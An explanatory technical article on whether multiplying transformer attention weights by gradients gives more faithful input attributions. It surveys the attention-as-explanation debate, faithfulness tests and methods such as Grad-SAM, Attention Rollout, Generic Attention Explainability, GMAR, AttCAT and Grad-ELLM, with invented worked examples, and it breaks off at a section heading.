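# Does multiplying attention by gradients make attributions more faithful?

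## Attention weights, gradients and what a faithful attribution must show

An attribution gives each part of a model's input a score that estimates how much that part mattered to one output. The parts are tokens (words or pieces of words) for a language model, and pixels or small square patches for an image model. Developers use attributions to find out why a model went wrong, and some people want to show them to doctors, judges and others who must decide whether to trust a prediction.

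Many attributions for transformers, the type of neural network behind most current language models and many image models, are based on either attention weights or gradients. An attention weight is the share given to one token when the model updates another. A gradient measures how fast the output changes when an input or a value inside the model changes slightly. Both can mislead, and several methods multiply them to try to get a more accurate attribution than either gives alone.

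*Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà, 2022) shows a restaurant review that BERT, a transformer for text, classed as negative. The review contains the words "the food was not good". An attribution for the output "negative" gives each of those words a number. Suppose, with invented figures, that the model gives "negative" a probability of 0.90 for this sentence alone. Deleting "not" lowers the probability to 0.10, deleting "good" raises it to 0.95, and deleting "the" changes nothing. A word's removal effect is the fall in the output when the word is deleted, so it is 0.80 for "not", −0.05 for "good" and 0 for "the".

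### How attention and gradients arise

A transformer turns every token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Attention is the step at which information moves between tokens. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced the design. In each layer the model computes three further vectors from each token: a query, a key and a value. To update one token, it takes the dot product of that token's query with every token's key, which gives one matching score per token. It divides the scores by the square root of the key length $d_k$ and applies the softmax function, which raises $e$ to the power of each score and divides by the total. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. These shares are the attention weights, and the output is the sum of the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight:

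$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

Each attention computation in a layer is called a head. The original transformer ran eight heads in parallel in each layer, and the base version of BERT has 12 layers of 12 heads, so a single sentence produces 144 tables of attention weights. Each layer also has a residual path, which adds the layer's input to its output. A token's vector can therefore reach later layers largely unchanged even where attention contributes little.

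A classifier outputs a score for each class. The gradient of one class score $S_c$ with respect to a number $x$ in the model, written $\partial S_c/\partial x$, is the rate at which the score changes as $x$ changes. If raising $x$ by 0.001 raises the score by 0.003, the gradient is about 3. One backward pass computes the gradient of $S_c$ with respect to every input, activation and attention weight.

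Because a token enters the model as a vector, its gradient is also a vector, which researchers have to reduce to a single score. They can take its length, which discards the sign, or its dot product with the token's own vector, which keeps the sign and is known as gradient times input. Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, call the first kind of score sensitivity and the second saliency. A linear model illustrates the difference. If $y = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, the gradient for $x_1$ is the coefficient $w_1$, but the amount $x_1$ adds to $y$ is $w_1x_1$, so a feature with a huge coefficient adds nothing when its value is zero.

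### Faithfulness and plausibility

An attribution is faithful if it matches what the model actually used, and plausible if it looks convincing to people. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, insist on separating the two because people cannot judge faithfulness by looking. Anyone who already understood how the model reached its answer would not need the explanation. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Its users would make better decisions because they could use the punctuation to spot errors, but the highlights would have nothing to do with the model's reasoning. The danger is greatest when the stakes are high. For example, a judge might accept a convincing but false account of why a model expects a defendant to reoffend. Luo, Ivison and colleagues (2021), in *Local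 Interpretations for Explainable Natural Language Processing*, warn that such unfaithful explanations can hide a model's biases.

Plausibility is easily mistaken for faithfulness. Ferrando and colleagues point out that their own method highlights "stomach aches" in the restaurant review, while gradient methods often miss such phrases. Readers would expect that phrase to matter, but a model may have learned to rely on some odd cue, and a faithful attribution would have to show that cue. The tests in which Ferrando and colleagues removed tokens and measured the change in BERT's output are better evidence of faithfulness.

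Jacovi and Goldberg also object to treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no property. Any explanation simpler than the model loses information, so there is always some input on which it fails. They want faithfulness judged by degree, for particular models, tasks and inputs. On that view, studies of attention multiplied by gradients should test whether the product is more faithful than attention or gradients alone, and in which of these cases.

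An attribution can be right about the rank, size or sign of each word's effect. Suppose one gives "not" 0.5, "good" 0.4 and "the" 0.1. It ranks the three words correctly by the strength of their effect, but it gets the sizes badly wrong, since "not" had sixteen times the effect of "good". It also gets the sign of "good" wrong, since that word counted against the output "negative". Rank is enough for finding the most important word, but finding which evidence counted against a diagnosis requires the sign. Any such list of scores is also limited because, as Jacovi and Goldberg observe, heatmaps treat the parts of an input as contributing independently. In this example, "not" has its large effect only because "good" follows it.

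Four kinds of test recur in this literature.

A randomization test replaces the model's learned weights with random ones, or trains the model on shuffled labels, and measures how much the attribution changes. If the attribution hardly changes, it depends little on what the model learned.

A deletion test removes the highest-scored parts first and measures how fast the output falls. A fast fall counts in the attribution's favour.

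An insertion test starts from an empty or blurred input, restores the highest-scored parts first, and measures how fast the output recovers. A fast recovery means the top-scored parts are enough to produce the output.

A known-answer test uses a task or a model whose designer knows which parts the output depends on. It measures how well the parts with the highest attribution scores match those known parts.

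Deletion and insertion tests both give the model inputs unlike anything it saw in training, such as a sentence with words removed or a photograph with grey squares, and the output may fall for that reason alone. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, could not find an experiment that distinguished a bad attribution from a misbehaving model or from the artifacts of a damaged input, so they turned to axioms.

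### Where attention weights mislead

An attention weight gives the share of a value vector that enters the sum. It carries no information about the value vector itself. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, wrote the output of a head for token $i$ as

$$y_i=\sum_j \alpha_{ij}\,f(x_j)$$

where $\alpha_{ij}$ is the attention weight and $f(x_j)$ is the value vector of token $j$ after the head's final linear step. A large weight on a vector close to zero adds almost nothing. They ran BERT on 992 passages from Wikipedia and found this happening with the separator, a special token that marks where one paragraph ends. The separator drew very large weights, but its vectors were short, and the larger the weight, the shorter the vector tended to be (a rank correlation of −0.69). Measured by the length of the weighted vector, its contribution was small. Anyone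 reading the weights alone would have listed the separator among the most important tokens in the text. Ordinary words showed almost no such cancellation, with a correlation of −0.06, so the error is worst for special tokens and punctuation.

Softmax also never produces negative weights, so attention cannot mark "good" as evidence against the output "negative". The formula does not include the class either, and the model computes one set of weights and uses it to derive the scores for all classes. For a photograph of a monkey holding a spoon, an attribution for "monkey" should differ from one for "spoon", but the attention weights are the same for both.

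Above the first layer, attention weighs vectors computed by earlier layers rather than the original tokens. Bastings and Filippova note that these vectors may already contain information from other positions, so a high weight at position five does not necessarily mean that the fifth word mattered.

Attention weights can fail to track a model's behaviour. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) studied a language model that was instructed not to use a certain word and sometimes used it anyway. In the cases where the pull towards the word was strongest, the forbidden word in the instruction received an average attention weight of 0.012 when the model obeyed and 0.011 when it did not, too small a difference to predict which it would do. These weights are averaged over heads and layers, which could hide a few heads that do differ.

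### The dispute over attention as explanation

The most contested objection to treating attention weights as explanations is that one can often change them without changing the output. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) tested this on text classification, question answering and inference between sentences. Most of the models were bidirectional LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads a text in both directions and produces one vector per word. A single attention layer then computed a weighted sum of these vectors, which the model used to make its prediction.

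"Attention is not Explanation" first compares attention with two other measures of a word's importance, the gradient for that word and the change in output when it is left out. It measures agreement with Kendall's τ, a rank correlation that is 1 when two orderings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. Across datasets and classes, the average τ between attention and gradients ranged from 0.08 to 0.47, and between attention and leave-one-out scores from 0.05 to 0.44. Gradients and leave-one-out scores mostly agreed with each other better than either did with attention.

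Next, Jain and Wallace kept the word vectors fixed and randomly shuffled the attention weights 100 times for each text. In many cases the prediction barely changed, even where the original weights had concentrated on a few words. Finally, they searched for adversarial weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but changed the output by no more than 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). They found very different weights for a large share of texts. In one negative film review, the original attention fell mainly on "waste". The adversarial weights fell on "was", and the model's score stayed at 0.01. Jain and Wallace argue that the two words cannot both be responsible for the score.

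There were exceptions. In hospital notes that did indicate diabetes, the prediction depended on a few highly indicative words, and shifting attention away from them changed the output. Attention also correlated much more strongly with gradients, at 0.48 to 0.84, in models that replaced the LSTM with a simple word-by-word encoder. Jain and Wallace suspect that the LSTM causes the weaker correlation because it mixes words together before attention weights them. If so, the finding is also relevant to transformers, which mix tokens in every layer.

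Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but disputed the adversarial ones. A trained model computes its attention weights with parameters that it learned together with all the others. Jain and Wallace instead set the weights directly, choosing new ones separately for each text. An average film review has about 179 weights to adjust, and only one output number had to stay steady, so it is unsurprising that they found alternatives. Finding a second explanation also doesn't show that the first is false.

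"Attention is not not Explanation" proposes four tests. One sets all attention weights equal. On a news dataset, this lowered the F1 score, a measure of accuracy, only from 0.964 to 0.960, so attention contributed little there and altering it could prove little. On the diabetes notes, the score fell from 0.775 to 0.706. Another test trains eight models from different random starting points to measure how much attention varies without adversarial training. On some datasets it varied a good deal, which makes the differences between original and adversarial attention less impressive.

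The third test fed attention weights from the LSTM to a simpler model that sees each word in isolation. If the weights are arbitrary, they should be of no help. The fourth trained a whole adversarial model, with one set of parameters for all texts, to match the original's predictions while moving its attention as far away as possible. Wiegreffe and Pinter then tried the adversary's weights in the simple model too, with these F1 scores:

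| Weights given to the simple model | Diabetes | Anemia | Film review sentences | Full film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple model | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Taken from the LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Taken from the adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The LSTM's weights helped everywhere, while the adversary's were usually harmful, though on the anemia notes the adversary had stayed closer to the original. So trained attention does pick up which words tend to matter for a task. This doesn't establish faithfulness, because weights that help a different model show only that the words are informative in general, not that the LSTM relied on them for a given text.

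Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversarial experiment supports the sceptics more than the title of their reply suggests. On all four datasets, they trained models that predicted about as well as the original with substantially different attention, though the differences were smaller than Jain and Wallace had reported. They conclude that attention may serve people who want a plausible account, but that their results should give pause to those who want the one faithful account.

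Serrano and Smith also found in the same year that the largest attention weights often don't fall on the representations that matter most. Pruthi and colleagues later trained models to put little attention on words that the models demonstrably relied on. Both sides argued mainly from experiments, as *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) points out, and mostly used networks with one attention layer, so their figures can't be assumed to hold for transformers. But in transformers too, a model's output does not generally determine its attention weights.

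### Where gradients mislead

Attention disagreed with gradients in Jain and Wallace's tests, but they were careful not to call gradients the ground truth. Gradients have faults too, though they avoid several of attention's: they have a sign, differ from class to class, and take in the whole computation from input to output, including the value vectors. Bastings and Filippova concluded that developers who want to know which words mattered should use methods based on gradients, relevance propagation or input removal, and saw no compelling reason to use attention.

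A gradient is local, so it describes the model at one input and gives no information about its behaviour further away. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) illustrates this with a single unit that outputs zero until its input reaches 10 and then rises one for one. The gradient jumps from 0 to 1 as the input passes 10, although the output hardly changes, and real networks contain thousands of such kinks.

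This makes gradients noisy. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) altered a photograph too slightly for anyone to notice. The classifier still named it correctly, but the gradients for a single pixel varied widely as the image changed. To reduce the noise in the maps, they added random noise to the image many times and averaged the results. The averaged map looks cleaner but may not be more faithful, because the network might really use the scattered pixels, as Smilkov and colleagues acknowledge. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) still leaves the question open.

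Depth can make the noise worse. Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Shattered Gradients Problem* that in a plain network, the correlation between the gradients at two typical inputs halves with every layer. After ten layers it is about 0.001, so the gradient at one input is almost useless for predicting the gradient at another. With residual paths and suitable normalization, the correlation falls only with the square root of the depth, so transformers, which have residual paths, should suffer less than plain networks. The proof concerns untrained networks, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect the problem to shrink during training.

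The remaining fault is saturation. When the output no longer responds to small changes, the gradient is near zero even for inputs that matter. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that a feature can move the output from 0 to 1 and still get a gradient of zero, because the function is flat at the actual input. This is a problem in practice because small changes often don't affect confident predictions. Taking the gradient of the raw class score instead of the probability avoids the flattening at the last step, but not deeper in the network, and transformers introduce other gradient errors.

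An attention weight can stay above zero where the class score is flat and the gradient vanishes. The gradient, in turn, can add what attention weights lack, which is whether an input counts for or against a particular class. Multiplying the two may still not give a better attribution, because the product is zero whenever either factor is zero, and noise in either factor carries into the result.

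## How attention and gradients are combined

The base version of BERT has 144 attention heads, so a text of 20 tokens produces 57,600 attention weights, each with its own gradient. An attribution has only 20 scores, one per token. The methods differ mainly in what they multiply and in how they reduce thousands of products to these scores.

### The product in one layer

Take one head $h$ in layer $\ell$. Its attention matrix $A^{(\ell,h)}$ has a row for each token that the layer updates and a column for each token it can draw on. The entry $A_{ij}$ is the weight that token $i$ gives to token $j$, and every row sums to one. The gradient matrix $G^{(\ell,h)}$ has the same shape and holds the gradient of the class score $S_c$ with respect to each weight:

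$$G^{(\ell,h)}_{ij}=\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^{(\ell,h)}_{ij}}$$

The plain product $A\odot G$ multiplies the attention and gradient matrices entry by entry. Suppose the attention weight from token $i$ to "not" is 0.5, and the score for "negative" rises at a rate of 2 as that weight grows. The product is then 1.0. If the weight is 0.9 but the gradient is zero, the product is zero.

Attention weights are never negative, so the sign of the product comes from $G$, and so does its dependence on the class. The gradient also brings in the value vectors. A head's output for token $i$ is $o_i=\sum_j A_{ij}v_j$, where $v_j$ is the value vector of token $j$, so the chain rule gives

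$$G_{ij}=\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial o_i}\cdot v_j$$

A very short value vector therefore makes the gradient small. This helps with BERT's separator token, which Kobayashi and colleagues found receives large attention weights but has short value vectors.

This gradient measures the effect of raising one attention weight while the others in its row stay fixed. This cannot happen in the model, because softmax forces the others to fall. The gradient also measures the effect only at the current attention weights, although one variant averages it along a path from zero attention to the actual weights.

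### Grad-SAM: rectify, then average everything

Barkan, Hauon and colleagues (2021), in *Grad-SAM*, reduced the products to token scores by simple averaging. Their method sets negative gradients to zero, a step known as rectification, and multiplies what remains by the attention weights. It then averages over all $L$ layers, all $H$ heads and all $N$ tokens that could attend to token $j$:

$$r_j=\frac{1}{LHN}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{i=1}^{N}A^{(\ell,h)}_{ij}\,\max\!\left(0,\,G^{(\ell,h)}_{ij}\right)$$

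A token scores highly if other tokens attend to it and more attention to it would raise the class score. Because $A$ has no negative entries, rectifying $G$ before multiplying gives the same result as rectifying the product.

Barkan and colleagues found that in BERT only a few attention weights in a text were active, while a great many were close to zero and had negative gradients. Each of these near-zero weights contributes little, but a thousand products of −0.001 would cancel two products of 0.5. Rectification prevents this by setting negative products to zero. It also means that no token can get a negative score, so Grad-SAM cannot mark "good" as evidence against "negative".

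The formula has to add up the attention that each token receives, which in the layout used here means adding down a column. Adding along a row of plain attention weights would give every token a total of one. Grad-SAM also assigns minus infinity to BERT's special tokens, on the grounds that they make poor explanations. This keeps the separator token out of the ranking, but it would also hide any real reliance the model has on it.

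### Attention Rollout: following paths through the layers

Grad-SAM treats position $j$ as if it held the same word in every layer, although above the first layer each position already mixes information from several words. *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) introduced Attention Rollout, which uses no gradients, to trace this mixture back to the input.

Because of the residual path, a token keeps its old content in each layer and adds what attention brings. Attention Rollout represents the old content with an identity matrix $I$, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. It averages the heads, adds the identity, rescales so that each row sums to one, and multiplies the matrices of all layers:

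$$\hat A^{(\ell)}=\tfrac12\Big(I+\frac1H\sum_h A^{(\ell,h)}\Big),\qquad R=\hat A^{(L)}\cdots\hat A^{(2)}\hat A^{(1)}$$

Ferrando and colleagues explain the multiplication as a sum over paths. Each token in each layer is a node, and each entry of $\hat A$ is the weight of a link between nodes. Multiplying the weights along a path gives that path's contribution, and one token's total contribution to another is the sum over all paths between them. If the link to "good" in layer 2 has a weight of 0.3, and the link from "good" to "not" in layer 1 has a weight of 0.4, that path adds 0.12 to the score for "not".

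The rows of $R$ still sum to one, so each row divides a final vector among the input tokens. This division is only a model of the network. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) treats it as a description of propagation through attention, not of how the hidden vectors evolve. The calculation omits value vectors and the feed-forward steps between attention layers, and its result is the same for every class. The factor of one half also assumes that the residual path and attention contribute equally in every layer.

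Abnar and Zuidema also proposed attention flow, which treats the attention weights as the capacities of pipes and computes the largest flow from each input token to the output. It is much slower than Attention Rollout, which later work has mostly built on.

### Generic Attention Explainability

Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, combined the product with this way of joining layers. Their method suits classifiers that have a class token, an extra token whose final vector the model uses to compute the class scores. BERT has one, and so do many image transformers. The algorithm is:

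1. Run the model and store every $A^{(\ell,h)}$. Then run a backward pass from the chosen class score to get every $G^{(\ell,h)}$.
2. Set $R=I$, since before any attention each token contains only itself.
3. In each layer, from first to last, rectify the products and average them over heads, then update $R$:

$$\bar A^{(\ell)}=\frac1H\sum_h\max\!\left(0,\,A^{(\ell,h)}\odot G^{(\ell,h)}\right),\qquad R\leftarrow R+\bar A^{(\ell)}R$$

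4. Read the class token's row of $R$, which holds one score per input token.

The update is the same as multiplying $R$ by $I+\bar A^{(\ell)}$, so the method is Attention Rollout with $\bar A$ in place of plain attention and without the rescaling.

### A worked example

Consider a tiny classifier with two layers of two heads each and three tokens: the class token, "not" and "good". The class of interest is "negative" and all figures are invented. In the first layer, the class token's row looks like this:

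| | Class token | "not" | "good" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head 1, attention | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Head 1, gradient | 0 | 2 | −1 |
| Head 1, product | 0 | 1.0 | −0.3 |
| Head 2, attention | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Head 2, gradient | 0.5 | −1 | 0.4 |
| Head 2, product | 0.2 | −0.1 | 0.2 |
| Products rectified, then averaged | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

Attention alone would favour "good", with an average weight of 0.4 against 0.3 for "not". The rectified product favours "not" by 0.5 to 0.1.

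The other two rows of $\bar A$ come from the same calculation. Suppose they are (0, 0.2, 0.1) for "not" and (0, 0.3, 0) for "good". Since $R$ starts as the identity, the first update gives

$$R=I+\begin{pmatrix}0.1&0.5&0.1\\0&0.2&0.1\\0&0.3&0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1.1&0.5&0.1\\0&1.2&0.1\\0&0.3&1.0\end{pmatrix}$$

In the second and last layer, only the class token's row of $\bar A$ can be non-zero, because the classifier uses no other vector. If that row is (0, 0.2, 0.4), the update adds 0.2 times the row for "not" and 0.4 times the row for "good" to the class token's row:

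$$(1.1,\,0.5,\,0.1)+0.2\,(0,\,1.2,\,0.1)+0.4\,(0,\,0.3,\,1.0)=(1.1,\,0.86,\,0.52)$$

The final scores are 0.86 for "not" and 0.52 for "good". Of the 0.86, 0.12 comes through "good", whose vector took in some of "not" in the first layer. Grad-SAM doesn't count such indirect paths. It sums each token's column of $\bar A$ over both layers and divides by six (two layers times three tokens), which gives 0.2 for "not" and 0.1 for "good".

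The result depends on whether attention and gradients are multiplied before or after averaging over the heads. In the first layer, multiplying within each head and then averaging gives "not" a value of 0.45 before rectification. Averaging each over the heads first and then multiplying would give 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. This value is lower because averaging first discards the information that the large weight and the large gradient are both in head 1.

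Rectification can also change the sign of a word's score. The two heads give "good" products of −0.3 and 0.2, which average −0.05. Rectifying within each head sets the −0.3 to zero and keeps the 0.2, so "good" gets a positive score even though its average product is negative.

Unlike averaging layers, multiplying them makes the ratio between words' scores depend on the scale of the model's class scores. Doubling all the class scores would double every gradient without changing the model's decisions. Grad-SAM's scores would also double, so "not" would still score twice as high as "good". In Generic Attention Explainability, a path with one attention link would count twice as much and a path with two links four times as much, so the ratio of "not" to "good" would rise from 1.65 to 1.89.

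The update also partly double counts later layers. The first layer's gradient already covers everything after it, including the second layer's attention, and the update then multiplies by the second layer's $\bar A$, which counts that layer again. Attention Rollout needs this multiplication because attention weights contain no information about later layers, but the case for it is weaker once $G$ is in the product.

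### Models with more than one kind of attention

Chefer and colleagues designed their 2021 method mainly for models in which one set of tokens attends to another, such as the words of a question attending to patches of a photograph. The method keeps a separate matrix $R$ for each pairing of token sets. The text-to-text and image-to-image matrices start as identities, while the text-to-image and image-to-text matrices start at zero because neither set of tokens contains information from the other yet.

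When text attends to the image, the update has to allow for earlier mixing on both sides. With $s$ for the side that attends and $q$ for the side it attends to, the rule is

$$R^{sq}\leftarrow R^{sq}+(\tilde R^{ss})^{\top}\,\bar A\,\tilde R^{qq}$$

The tilde marks a rescaling. Multiplying by gradients usually makes the accumulated part of $R$ small compared with the identity, so the method subtracts the identity, scales each remaining row to sum to one, and adds the identity back. It rescales only for attention between the two sides. An object detector's decoder has one token per detected object, and the row for that token shows which parts of the image contributed to the detection.

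### Transformer Attribution

Generic Attention Explainability simplifies an earlier method by the same three researchers. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, multiplied the gradient by propagated relevance instead of attention. Propagated relevance begins as a score of 1 on the chosen class and passes back through every layer under rules that aim to keep the total constant. Each attention weight then has a relevance $P_{ij}$, its share of that total, and the method uses these in place of $A$:

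$$\bar A^{(\ell)}=\frac1H\sum_h\max\!\left(0,\,G^{(\ell,h)}\odot P^{(\ell,h)}\right)$$

The layers join as before, through products of $I+\bar A$.

Because relevance passes through all parts of the network, $P$ reflects components that $A$ ignores. $P$ can also be negative. With attention, a negative gradient always gives a score of zero after rectification, but with relevance, a gradient of −1 and a relevance of −0.2 give a product of 0.2, which rectification keeps. The link then counts as positive evidence even though more attention on it would lower the class score.

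The method also needs a propagation rule for every type of layer, and its rules covered only attention within a single set of tokens. Chefer and colleagues replaced $P$ with $A$ partly to remove that restriction and partly to make the method easier to implement.

### Other ways to treat negative gradients

Most later methods kept the rectification. In *Transformer Interpretability from Perspective of Attention and Gradient*, Cui, Fan and Chen (2026) looked for the original reason and found little justification. The 2021 paper cites the 2020 paper, which explains only that keeping positive products resembles positive relevance. The researchers tried two alternatives within Generic Attention Explainability, using either the full signed gradient or its absolute value.

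With absolute values, the maps no longer distinguished between classes. They highlighted every object the model had learned to recognise and left out the background. With the full gradient, when a photograph showed two kinds of animal, the method gave positive scores to the target animal and negative scores to the other, with less background noise than the rectified version. When a photograph showed only one kind, the map covered the object poorly and sometimes highlighted the background.

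Cui and colleagues suggest that in a photograph of a single object, all 1,000 classes depend on the same region, so positive and negative evidence can't be separated spatially. They add a second class to the image so that the negative scores can fall outside the target object. This evidence comes from looking at example images, so it bears more on plausibility than on faithfulness.

If $\bar A$ contains negative entries, multiplying the layers can turn two pieces of counter-evidence into support, because a path through two negative links has a positive product. Methods that add the layers instead avoid this problem.

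### Gradient Attention Rollout

Jacob Gildenblat published Gradient Attention Rollout as code in the repository *Explainability for Vision Transformers (in PyTorch)*. The method is close to Generic Attention Explainability. It multiplies attention by the gradient of the target class, averages over heads, removes negative values, and rolls out the result. The repository also has a filter that drops the weakest entries in each layer to reduce noise.

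Orobix's published software module *vit_explainability* averages $A\odot G$ over the heads before setting negative values to zero. In the worked example, this order would give "good" zero in the first layer instead of 0.1, and "not" 0.45 instead of 0.5. The code then sets the lowest 90% of entries to zero by default, adds the identity matrix, rescales, and multiplies the layers' matrices together. By default, it uses only four of the model's layers to save memory.

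This code does not compute $A\odot G$, because it pairs attention matrices with gradients from the wrong layers. It stores attention during the forward pass, from the earliest layer to the latest, and gradients during the backward pass, from the latest to the earliest. It then pairs the two lists in order without reversing either. With the default settings, it multiplies the attention of block 6 by the gradient of block 11, and the attention of block 11 by the gradient of block 6. It also rescales incorrectly, dividing each column by the sum of the row with the same number, so the rows need not sum to one. Evaluations that use this module therefore test a different method from the Gradient Attention Rollout it describes.

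### GMAR and FocusViT: weighting whole heads

Researchers can also use gradients to decide which attention heads matter. This idea goes back to Grad-CAM, a method for an older type of image model called a convolutional network. Grad-CAM weights each of a layer's feature maps by its average gradient, adds the maps together and sets negative totals to zero. Chefer and colleagues adapted it as a baseline, replacing the feature maps with the heads of the last attention layer.

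*GMAR* (2025) applies head weights throughout the network. It measures the overall size of a head's gradients, either as the sum of their absolute values or as the square root of the sum of their squares, and divides by the total over all heads. With absolute values, the weight of head $h$ is

$$w_h=\frac{\sum_{i,j}|G^{(h)}_{ij}|}{\sum_{h'}\sum_{i,j}|G^{(h')}_{ij}|}$$

The method multiplies each head's whole attention matrix by this one number and then rolls out the weighted attention. The tokens within a head therefore keep the proportions that attention gave them. In the worked example, if we count only the class token's row, head 1 gets a weight of 0.61 and head 2 gets 0.39. The weighted attention is 0.34 for "not" and 0.38 for "good", which is the same misleading order as in plain attention. The method also discards the sign of the gradients, so a head whose gradients are all strongly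 negative gets a large weight.

The published algorithm also computes a single set of head weights and uses it in every layer, although head 3 in one layer has no special connection with head 3 in the next. Its update is $R\leftarrow RA_w+\alpha I$, where $A_w$ is the weighted attention and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the residual path. Because the update adds the identity after multiplying, two layers give $A_1A_2+\alpha A_2+\alpha I$. The term $\alpha A_1$ is missing, so the result leaves out information that a token picks up in the first layer and carries unchanged through the second.

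Ali, Raza and colleagues (2026), in *FocusViT*, combined head weights with the entrywise product. They use the same formula for $w_h$ but apply it in each layer separately, and the map for a layer is

$$\sum_h w_h\,\max\!\left(0,\,A^{(\ell,h)}\odot G^{(\ell,h)}\right)$$

The gradient enters twice here, once for each link and once for the head as a whole. With the same weights as before, "not" scores 0.61 and "good" scores 0.08.

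FocusViT adds layers together because, Ali and colleagues argue, repeated multiplication makes attributions fade or blur. It also leaves out the early layers, whose attention they consider noisy. They try different starting layers on a validation set and keep the one that scores best on a faithfulness measure, such as a deletion or insertion test, so success on such tests is partly a result of tuning.

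Their description sometimes calls $G$ the gradient of the loss and sometimes relates it to the class score. The difference matters when rectification removes negative values. The usual training loss falls as the score of the correct class rises, so keeping the positive gradients of the loss would select the evidence against that class. The method makes sense only if $G$ is the gradient of the class score.

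### AttCAT: adding the token's own vector

Qiang, Pan and colleagues (2022), in *AttCAT*, differentiate with respect to the tokens' vectors instead of the attention weights. Let $x_i^{(\ell)}$ be the vector of token $i$ after layer $\ell$. AttCAT multiplies it by its own gradient, which is gradient times input applied inside the network, and then by the token's attention weight $a_i$. It averages over heads and adds up the layers:

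$$r_i=\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\frac1H\sum_h a_i^{(\ell,h)}\left(\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_i^{(\ell)}}\cdot x_i^{(\ell)}\right)$$

The vector $x_i$ contains what arrived through the residual path as well as what attention added. Qiang and colleagues cite a finding that information in BERT goes through the residual path about three times as often as through attention. A product of attention weights and their gradients largely misses the information from the residual path. They keep negative values so that the sign shows whether a token counted for or against the class. They add layers instead of multiplying them because attention in some deep layers is almost uniform, and multiplying by a uniform matrix removes the differences between tokens.

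The attention factor is harder to justify. Qiang and colleagues include it to capture interactions between tokens, but the gradient of $x_i^{(\ell)}$ already passes through the attention of every later layer. Their formula also refers only to the attention weights of token $i$, without specifying how to turn either the row of weights that the token gives or the column that it receives into the single number $a_i$.

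### Grad-ELLM: explaining the next word

Decoder-only language models, such as Llama and Mistral, produce text one token at a time and have no class token. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, therefore explain each generated token separately. Their method, Grad-ELLM, takes the score of the next token as $S_c$ and uses the attention output $o_t$ at the last position $t$.

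Each number in that output vector is a channel. The gradient of $S_c$ with respect to channel $k$ gives a channel weight, $g_k=\partial S_c/\partial o_{t,k}$. Each earlier token $i$ has a token weight $\lambda_i$, which comes from attention, and a value vector with entries $v_{ik}$. The score of token $i$ in one layer is

$$r_i=\max\Big(0,\;\sum_k g_k\,\lambda_i\,v_{ik}\Big)$$

If $\lambda_i$ is the ordinary attention weight, this product is $A\odot G$ again, because the sum $\sum_k g_kv_{ik}$ is the gradient with respect to the attention weight, by the chain rule given earlier. For a single head, Grad-ELLM would then equal the last position's row of the rectified product.

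Unlike the other methods, Grad-ELLM replaces the attention weights. Softmax tends to concentrate attention on a few tokens, which makes the maps sparse. Huang and Chan instead rescale the query-key matching scores to run from 0 to 1. Scores of 2, 1 and 0, which softmax turns into 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, become 1, 0.5 and 0. They hope this reveals tokens that resemble the ones the model attended to. But the model itself used the softmax weights, so the rescaled scores can credit a token that got almost no attention. The token with the lowest score always gets zero, whatever its gradient.

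Grad-ELLM combines the scores from a selected number of layers. For each model and dataset, Huang and Chan try 1, 4, 8, 16 and 32 layers and keep the number that does best on the faithfulness evaluation they use for their main results. FocusViT has an adjustable part that was also tuned on a measure of faithfulness.

### The choices side by side

All of these methods except Attention Rollout use a gradient, and none of them averages attention and gradients over heads before multiplying. The table shows where they differ.

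| Method | Gradient with respect to | Multiplied by | Rectification | Heads | Layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention Rollout | No gradient | – | None needed | Averaged | Multiplied, with identity |
| Grad-SAM | Attention weights | Attention weights | Within each head | Averaged after multiplying | Averaged |
| Generic Attention Explainability | Attention weights | Attention weights | Within each head | Averaged after multiplying | Multiplied, with identity |
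| Transformer Attribution | Attention weights | Propagated relevance | Within each head | Averaged after multiplying | Multiplied, with identity |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | Attention weights | Attention weights | After averaging heads | Averaged after multiplying | Multiplied, with identity and rescaling |
| GMAR | Attention weights, reduced to one size per head | Whole attention matrix of the head | None; sign discarded | Weighted by gradient size | Multiplied, identity added after each step |
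| AttCAT | Token vectors | Token vectors and attention weights | None; sign kept | Averaged after multiplying | Added |
| FocusViT | Attention weights | Attention weights | Within each head | Weighted by gradient size after multiplying | Added, early layers skipped |
| Grad-ELLM | Attention output | Stretched query–key scores and value vectors | After adding channels | No separate averaging step | Combined over a tuned number of layers |

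## The argument that the product estimates the effect of removal

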